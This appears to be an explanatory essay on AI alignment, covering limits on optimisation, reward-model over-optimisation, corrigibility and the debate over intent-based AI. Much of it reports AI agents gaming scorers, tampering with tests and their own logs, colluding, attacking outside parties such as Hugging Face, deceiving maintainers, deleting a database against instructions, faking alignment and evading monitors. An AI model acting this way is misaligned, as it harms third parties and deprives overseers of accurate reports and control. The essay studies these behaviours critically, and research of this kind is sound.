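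Cohen and his co-authors fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the problem could matter in practice, though they thought current systems were too weak to show it fully. They suggested a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which in effect means predicting more pessimistically what the person would do. Like Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent, an AI following this rule would lose some useful actions along with the dangerous ones.

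Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed replacing KL with another measure, the chi-squared divergence, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025):

χ² = Σ Q(a)² / γ(a) − 1

Because χ² squares the probabilities, it heavily penalizes a large increase in a rare action. In the example where the AI carries out the dangerous plan 1% of the time, χ² is about 100, although KL is only 0.08. The measure also covers how often the AI reaches each situation, not only which action it takes there, because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different situations.

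The three kinds of limit differ greatly in what they allow. A 1% quantiliser has a KL of 4.6 nats and a χ² of 99. If designers use one of these numbers as their only limit, and the dangerous plan has a base probability of one in a million, the highest possible probability of that plan is:

| Limit | Highest probability of the dangerous plan |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
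| χ² of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |

An AI would reach these worst cases only if that plan scored much higher than the others. But a hard search looks for high scores wherever they are, so a designer worried about rare disasters has good reason to limit the individual probabilities or χ² instead of relying on KL alone.

### How much human feedback can support

In September 2026, a new study measured how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of human comparisons behind a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, first worked out a theoretical limit. If the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and developers have M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average improvement is at most

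σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. More data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer, larger reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests and found the number of candidates at which the gold score peaked. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The pattern held when about a third of the labels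 were wrong, though the fit was slightly looser. For the smallest model, however, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

As a rough rule, the result suggests that developers can increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For best-of-n selection, the theory suggests that n can grow somewhere between the square root of M and M itself. A fixed budget would be too small for a reward model trained on a lot of data and too large for one trained on very little.

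Like the 2022 experiments, these measure average quality rather than rare disasters and use a model in place of people. The largest search had a KL divergence of about 8 nats. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to be worse for long-running agents, because their many successive choices can take them much further from any trusted sample. They leave testing with human judgements and training the language model itself to later work.

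## The view that intentions should guide an AI without being scored

Quantilisers, thresholds and KL limits all give an AI a score and restrict how far it may push that score. Some researchers think the mistake is using a score at all. They argue that the danger comes from an AI that searches for whatever rates highest on a model of people's wishes, and that developers don't have to build such an AI.

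### Caring about the work or about the grade

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this view in two essays in 2022. He considered designs with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. The grader could be a model of one person's approval, or a mathematical definition of what humanity would say about each possible future. If the actor aims only for a high grade, it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, so the grader must not overrate any plan the actor comes up with. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

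His example is a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first it makes little difference. But a boy who cares about her evaluations plans by consulting a model of his mother. Because she has a crush on the gym teacher, the model gives slightly better ratings to plans that put him near the teacher, so he drifts away from his schoolwork. When he is much cleverer, he may discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees makes the model return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He would then do that, while a boy who cares about working hard would have no reason to.

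The boy can still make mistakes. A reader imagined him learning that brain surgery might cure distraction and asking a friend to operate on him. Turner agreed that the boy could overrate such a plan, but replied that the boy isn't looking for plans he will overrate and would want to avoid them. Similarly, an AI that cares about the car staying pink rejects the film once it predicts that the film will peel, but an AI that cares about the owner saying yes at the inspection would still use the film, because it gets that yes.

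Turner doesn't object to evaluating plans as such. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using his judgement as a guide. He would resemble the boy at the blackboard only if his goal in life were to find the plan he would rate the most fun.

The argument seems right about motives, but the person is also protected partly by considering few plans. An AI that ranks millions of plans will probably find some that it wrongly judges to be good, even if it cares about the car. Turner answers that an AI that cares about results would anticipate this and choose which plans are worth considering. That requires it to know where its judgement is unreliable, which was also the difficulty with correcting for the optimiser's curse.

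### Approval of one action at a time

Christiano had suggested another way to avoid giving an AI goals of its own. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each action Arthur could take next, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected this design to cope well with mistakes that would be serious in an agent with goals. For example, if Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, the only problem is that Arthur can't use all his intelligence to devise excellent plans, and Hugh can fix that by trial and error.

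Arthur differs from an agent that tries to collect approval. Suppose Hugh would rate action X at 0.6 and action Y at 0.7, but doing X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2. An agent that wants the highest recorded rating does X and receives 0.8. Arthur compares both actions by the same standard, so he does Y, which Hugh would rate higher whether his ratings are normal (0.7 to 0.6) or inflated (0.9 to 0.8).

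A participant in the discussion of this example pointed out a remaining danger. Arthur has no built-in reason to seize control of the ratings, but if he came to believe that he would seize control and then give the takeover full marks, the takeover would become his highest-rated action and he would carry it out. Outsiders might try to plant such a belief.

Arthur also still takes whichever action scores highest, and one reader asked whether this was the goal-directed behaviour the proposal was meant to avoid. Turner thinks the danger depends on how many actions Arthur can choose from. If his next action is to press one of a hundred keys on a keyboard, it can hardly deceive Hugh. If it is to send a 300-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^1200 possibilities, and a clever agent will probably find some that earn a high rating whatever their merits. An agent can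 therefore over-optimise for approval even when it looks only one step ahead.

In another essay on Arbital, Christiano extended the idea to "act-based" agents, which work from a person's preferences about the matter at hand rather than her long-term goals. This made him more optimistic about AI control, but he admitted it was unclear at what scale outcomes are robust to errors. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano was too optimistic about robustness.

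Christiano's definition of alignment also refers to a motive rather than a score. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what she wants. An AI that buys apples because it thinks she wants them is aligned even if she wanted something else. Researchers often call this intent alignment. This definition treats mistakes about facts, psychology and morality as separate problems, although an aligned AI would also be trying to find out what she wants.

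The definition of intent alignment leaves open how the AI should choose its actions. An AI could try to do what its operator wants by ranking ten million plans according to a model of her satisfaction, and it would then find plans that the model mistakenly rates highly. Intent alignment rules out an AI that understands its operator but is indifferent to her, but further design choices determine whether the AI over-optimises.

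### Making correction the only goal

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not to manipulate the people who correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AIs whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, called principals, "to guide, correct, and control them." Harms, a researcher at MIRI, set out the idea in 2024. In his example, a principal asks for coffee, and the AI confirms that she wants a plain hot cup, checks that it won't burn her and that nobody will mind, and then brings it. A corrigible AI prefers actions that people can see, understand and reverse.

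This AI needs little knowledge of human values because its principal decides what is worth doing. It also accepts correction because that is its goal, not because it is uncertain. It should therefore avoid the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI stops deferring as it learns more.

Harms wants corrigibility to be the only goal because an AI with other aims has a reason to protect them from change. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), which restates his proposal for a wider audience, warns that AI companies are on course to give very capable AIs goals that conflict with corrigibility. But a purely corrigible AI would be easy to misuse. If its principal ordered a bioweapon, it would check repeatedly that she understood the consequences and then build one. Harms would therefore give control only to wise and benevolent representatives, who could instruct the AI to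 refuse such requests from ordinary users.

Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, as maximising the principal's power. Roughly, a person has power if things go better by some set of values when her actions express those values than when they express others. In simplified form,

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random from a fixed range. f(v′, v) is the world the AI creates for someone who holds values v′ but acts as if she held v. The outer v measures how good that world is according to v.

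Suppose that serving a set of values is worth 10 by those values and 0 by any other. An AI that always serves the values people's actions express scores 10 − 0 = 10. Another AI does the same when people's actions don't match their values, but when they do match, it makes the world worth −100 by almost anyone's standards. It scores

10 − (−100) = 110

Since people's actions usually do reflect their values, the second AI would ruin the real world.

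Harms disclosed this error himself in 2025, discarded the definition, and said that none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed it. The error shows that a definition of restraint can contain a disastrous mistake that a maximiser would exploit. A defender of the proposal replied that formal definitions matter little for how people build AI now. If so, the proposal depends on training to produce the right disposition.

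Harms had hoped that even a partly corrigible AI would let people correct its remaining flaws. He still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, but he has become less confident that developers can reach it in small steps. A small improvement in behaviour may require a very different program, and developers may remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it.

The idea also remains almost untested. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen doubted that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligence behave better on an early enough attempt.

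### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether people have the kind of preferences that an AI could maximise. People construct preferences from reasons and values, often in response to a particular choice. They may have no common scale for values such as friendship and money, and their preferences change with time and context. A single ranking of outcomes would leave out much of this.

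Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI with standards that suit its social role, and they think everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. They also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't combine into one utility function.

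The standards of the painting trade cover much of what the owner of the pink car never thought to mention. A good painter uses a finish that lasts, so she wouldn't use the peeling film even if it delighted the customer, and she wouldn't hire a guard that nobody asked for. These standards help most if the AI treats them as conditions that its work must meet. If it searches for the plan that a model of good workmanship rates highest, it is again maximizing a score. The trade also has no standards for jobs that nobody has done before.

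Developers now publish descriptions of the role they want their models to play. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. It also tells them to stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects when working autonomously, and not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources.

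In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions without giving it the goal of preventing such actions everywhere.

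Both companies therefore describe an agent that acts within limits rather than a quantity to maximise. But a developer can still train a model by having another model grade its answers against such a document and reinforcing the highest-graded ones. If the standard in the document is good judgement, this training also rewards answers that the grader wrongly scores as meeting it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper provides its training signal. The risk is lower if the system's training goal is largely independent of the helper's output, for example if developers use the helper only to inspect the system for hidden goals. Developers could therefore keep some helpers out of training and use them only for inspection, though they would lose an easy source of feedback.

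### Whether planning and training need a score

Turner's criticism doesn't apply to grades used in training. He argues that rewards shape how a system thinks but need not become what it cares about, so a developer could use a grader to train an AI that cares about diamonds rather than grades. This is possible, but training still favours behaviour that gets the highest grades, including behaviour that exploits the grader's errors, as it did in the experiments with gold reward models. An AI that never tries to get a high grade may therefore still have learned habits that exploit those errors.

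One objection to Turner is that competition may favour harder search, because an AI that looks for the best possible plan will beat an equally capable AI that doesn't. Turner thinks the reverse is true, because an AI that considers every plan has to spend effort protecting its judgement from the most misleading ones, while the other AI never considers them.

His reply works against exhaustive search, but less well against search that is only more extensive than a rival's. A firm whose AI compares a thousand designs may outperform one whose AI compares twenty, long before either finds a bad design that it mistakes for a good one. The first firm has a reason to stop when the AI's errors start to cost it money, but it may go on for longer if other people bear the cost.

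Another critic argued that when an AI has no existing behaviour to copy and can't practise, it must plan with a model of the world and optimise some learned estimate of what is good. Much of what people want from a superintelligence is like this. Turner accepts that an agent compares plans, but wants it to choose a limited number carefully and compare only those. Designers would then need an AI that judges well when to stop searching, so the problem of mild optimisation would remain, but it would concern the AI's habits of thought.

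### Whether small errors in motivation are fatal

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives. They think at least one drive is likely to be open-ended, so the AI could always satisfy it slightly better by using more matter and energy. They argue that a superintelligence acting on such drives would leave nothing that people value. Yudkowsky describes two possible approaches to alignment. Developers could build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, or a corrigible one that wants something else but doesn't take over. He thinks people can't currently do either, for different reasons.

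The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he replied to the book, accepts much of this. He grants that an AI optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term outcomes will produce a result that is roughly worthless to people. He even expects an AI with perfect long-term values to take over, though with better results. But he thinks small errors matter much less in an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue.

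His main reason is that a refusal works as a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds, without looking for the most honest action possible. She isn't minimising the number of lies she tells either, since she may refuse to lie today even if she knows that this will lead her to tell five lies later.

Suppose an AI has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Carlsmith compares using schmonesty to filter actions to sorting photographs of cats, which a program can do well even with an odd concept of a cat. Asking the program for the most cat-like image possible would test the concept far more severely. Even if the most "schmonest" action were very strange, it would not necessarily involve taking over the world, whereas almost any long-term goal gives an AI some reason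 to seek power.

Carlsmith recognises that a strong goal will also search for gaps in a filter, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. Suppose a filter wrongly lets through one harmful plan in 1,000, independently for each plan. If the AI's goal leads it to try 5,000 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

With only ten harmful plans available, the chance is about 1%. This is why Carlsmith wants developers to restrict what an AI is able to do as well as what it is willing to do. It is also hard to decide how much weight to give the refusal. With too little, the AI will lie when the stakes are high enough, and with too much, it may be so cautious about lying that it becomes useless.

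Yudkowsky and Soares answer the comparison with sorting photographs by saying that they expect a superintelligence to constantly meet situations radically unlike its training, because it is more intelligent and has more options. Today's AIs may meet such situations only occasionally. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to deny an AI harmful options while they increase its abilities, then train and test it at the new level before giving it more freedom. He also points out that current models apply their training fairly well to new situations.

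He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have shown at most that an AI's motives will be imperfect. Their conclusion also requires an argument that a slightly different form of corrigibility, one that produces identical behaviour in training and testing, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. He hasn't seen anyone make that argument.

*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* gives one reason to expect refusals to erode. Someone who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays will leave free money on the ground, be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change. Competent research requires some long-term goals, which would similarly give an AI an incentive to merge or remove goals that apply only in certain contexts. The AI might have the same incentive to remove a rule that forbids lying now regardless of the consequences later. Gillen adds that the strength of the incentive varies and that he doesn't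 know how hard such inconsistencies are to remove. Carlsmith doubts that inconsistency over time harms an agent enough to make it abandon its principles.

Neither side would want to rely on these refusals in a superintelligence. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to trust that smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives will reject power. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, if they follow instructions about as reliably as today's, could help researchers find a safer method before anyone has to take that risk. His case is strongest for systems whose harmful options people can still count and restrict, but Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case for a superintelligence with thousands of ways around any rule.

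## Whether today's AI agents hold back when they know what was intended

Carlsmith's hope depends on how reliably today's models follow instructions when they could achieve more by breaking them. Researchers test this by giving an agent a task that it can appear to complete in a way its user plainly doesn't want. Many of these tests are for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In the most useful tests, researchers also check that the agent knows what the user intended, or tell it to act on that intention.

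### Models that could say what the user wanted

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model two sets of tasks and published the results in June 2025 as *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In the first set, made up of AI research problems, o3 could often see the code that would score it. It exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. In the second, a much larger set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. When one task asked for a faster program, o3 tampered with the clock that measured the program's speed.

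The researchers asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Asking it to solve the task by the intended method made little difference. So o3 cheated even though it could work out what people wanted. This is the gap between understanding and caring that Soares described. But a correct answer when asked doesn't show that o3 considered the question while it was working.

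*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared o3 with four other models in four scenarios, three of them adapted from earlier tests. Again o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 cheated less than Claude 3.7. The ranking is more informative than any single cheating rate, because small changes to the prompt could alter the results considerably and another language model judged the results.

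Instructions worked better on some other models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that they were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts on tasks especially prone to them. It also found that a simple instruction not to cheat greatly reduced shortcuts in the new models, though it had often failed with the old one. The effect of telling an agent to hold back therefore seems to depend heavily on its training.

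Agents have also ignored such instructions in ordinary use. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. The instruction was clear, but one case can't show how often agents ignore clear instructions.

### What a model learns when cheating pays

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They used invented documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

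The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to cheating. Although nobody had trained it to do either, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims in 50% of its responses to questions about its goals, and it sabotaged the work 12% of the time when asked to work on code for a safety project.

The researchers then changed how the training instructions described the cheating. When the instructions called it acceptable, the model cheated as much as before, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

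A possible explanation is that, under ordinary instructions, each successful cheat rewards the model for doing what it knows people don't want, and the model may carry that lesson over to other tasks. If the instructions permit cheating, it has less of that lesson to carry over. This suggests that models represent what people intend and that training can teach them to act against it. However, permitting cheating only limits how far bad behavior spreads to other tasks, so developers who want an agent that doesn't cheat still have to fix the tasks or catch the cheating.

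In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the method while admitting that it sounds insane. He presumes that it would not fully work on a sufficiently advanced AI, but that the problem it addresses would not fully arise in one either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up the Anthropic study outside a company's production training and, as its title indicates, found some of the same effect.

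Other experiments suggest that the kind of training is a cause. Models exploited the wording or scoring of their tasks substantially more often after reinforcement learning for reasoning, but only slightly more often when given a larger reasoning budget. Precautions taken when the models were used reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

### Cheating in the tests of 2026

By mid-2026, models cheated often enough to spoil measurements. METR (2026) tried to find the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy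 that the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

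METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measure of what the model can do. The gap between the first and last rows shows how much of the model's apparent success on long tasks came from cheating. METR also believes the wording of the prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a measured cheating rate depends on both the model and the prompt.

In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, defining it as any action outside the scope of the task. Every model it tested attempted to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The rate was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

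AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. This is mildly reassuring, because the argument about hard search gives reason to expect more exploitation from stronger systems. But the five models were close in ability, and with 475 runs, chance alone can easily shift a rate by two or three percentage points.

The models were also less candid than o3 had been. When AISI asked them afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They often hadn't mentioned these actions in their written reasoning either. Some may have concealed what they knew, and others may have thought the shortcut was allowed.

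### Actions far outside the task

The largest known case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started an experiment with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

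Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness didn't let anyone in. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag not obtained by the intended route. OpenAI had not included that check. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% altered parts of it, though only in small ways that the investigators could see.

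The agents therefore knew which route they were meant to take. An agent that wanted to follow that route would gain nothing by faking it, but these agents treated it as a test to get past. Yudkowsky had similarly warned that an AI scored on its programmers' satisfaction might act on the programmers to raise its score.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also recognised the attack itself as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. One agent recognised that another was acting maliciously and decided not to participate.

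Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, but this isn't good evidence of restraint, since many may not have found it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". Their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

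AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a second case from later the same month, and gives a clearer count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI had asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks. The models had live internet access, and their developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. In some runs, agents took action against real people and organisations.

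| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. He refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent. None of the agents tried to break out of the isolated environment AISI ran them in.

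According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. AISI did not tell the agents to leave everyone else on the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But agents overstepped even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

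Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for similar cases, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no others as severe. This suggests that such incidents are very rare, if Claude is good at recognising them.

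### Whether newer models do better

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant harmful code in software that other people rely on.

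In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security writer Sarah Gooding finds something "unintentionally comical" in the contrast between OpenAI's description of a better-aligned model and results like these. The two can both be true, because OpenAI's claim covers many kinds of restriction, while AISI measured one kind of action in a setting with an obvious opportunity for it. A more skilful model may also get further with such an attack, so some of the increase may reflect ability rather than willingness. But a better average doesn't help a user harmed by such an attack, and an agent that oversteps less often can still do more damage if a larger share of its attempts succeed.

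A low rate of visible misbehaviour is also hard to interpret. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

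### Three explanations

Agents may go too far because training has taught them to pursue a high score regardless of what people intended. This explanation fits the Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with a scorer very well, as it does the finding that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models exploit their tasks more. OpenAI has also begun to track what it calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it.

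The same incident contains evidence against the simplest version, in which training taught the agents only to raise their own final scores. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused, unless it had already given up hope of a good one. Some had given up, and recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left or reminded agents that their own runs were already spoiled.

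A different possibility is that agents do care about what people intended but give it too little weight. Suppose an agent counts success as 1 and subtracts 0.3 for breaking the rules, and cheating works 95% of the time. Cheating is then worth

0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65

The agent stays honest if an honest attempt has a 90% chance of success, but cheats if the chance is 50% or the task is impossible. An instruction to hold back might double the penalty to 0.6, which lowers the value of cheating to 0.35. The agent would then be honest on the 50% task but would still cheat on the impossible one. This matches much of the evidence. Most runs show no cheating, instructions and other precautions often reduce it without eliminating it, and it is especially likely on impossible tasks.

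But an agent that cares only about its score could behave exactly the same way. If it expects the graders to catch and reject about 32% of its cheating, cheating is again worth about 0.65 to it. It may take an instruction not to cheat as a sign that someone is likely to check. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need situations where the agent firmly believes that nobody can check, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. METR observed substantial reasoning about being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol.

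A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the system may simply be trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator help it do so. AISI similarly attributes its incident partly to persistence, and describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. This account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why knowing the rules didn't restrain the agent more, since a conscientious person also tries hard and still rejects some methods.

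The third explanation is that agents misjudge the limits of the task. This is most plausible when the instructions were incomplete or false, as in the AISI and Anthropic tests. A model that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to think it is harming anyone, and a model playing the attacker in a hacking exercise may regard deception as part of the role. AISI can't yet say when its agent understood that its actions were real, and its analysis so far has given mixed results.

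Misjudgement can't explain the behaviour of o3, which could say that what it did was not what the user wanted, or of the Hugging Face agents, which recognised that the attack was out of scope. It may not fully explain Anthropic's incidents either. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company's later assessment contradicts its July explanation and found bias in the models' reasoning. If an agent tends to believe whatever lets it continue, its drive to finish is partly responsible for its mistake about the limits. In the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. That suggests it knew people would object, though an agent playing an attacker might do the same.

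No single explanation covers every case. The one that probably fits the overall pattern best is that agents give too little weight to people's intentions, since they respect limits in most runs but break them more often when honest work fails. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they hold back because they care what people want or because they expect to be caught if they don't.

### Why none of this tests a true intention target

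As far as anyone knows, no developer has built an AI whose target is what its designers meant. Developers ask for something close to this in documents they publish, but their training can still reward behaviour that nobody intended. When such a model understands its user's intention but ignores it, understanding the intention wasn't enough to make it the model's target. Loosemore and Davis could reply that an AI whose target was its designers' intention would behave differently, and these incidents would not refute them.

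Good behaviour isn't conclusive either, because a model whose only goal was to satisfy its graders could behave just as well while they were checking.

The harm in these cases also came from a different source than the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect in a well-aimed AI, which is plans that the definition of the intention wrongly rates as good. Any reasonable definition of what the users meant would rule out tampering with a clock or attacking another company, and some of the agents said so. The incidents are therefore evidence about whether models care what people intend, but they provide very little evidence about the errors a hard search would find in a definition of that intention. The experiments with gold reward models came closer to measuring those errors, with another model in place of the designers.

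A direct test would need good evidence of what a model is aiming at, perhaps from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. Researchers would then have to make the model search harder and compare the results with what its designers wanted after careful thought. They would also need tasks that the model can complete honestly, because on an impossible task the designers' wish for a result conflicts with their wish for an honest method, and they may never have said which matters more.

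The models that didn't call their cheating wrong may be the closest examples of an error in the target itself. If their answers were sincere, their idea of what the task allowed differed from AISI's, and a model that faithfully pursued that idea would still overstep. If they were hiding what they knew, their answers are further evidence that they understood the rules and broke them anyway.
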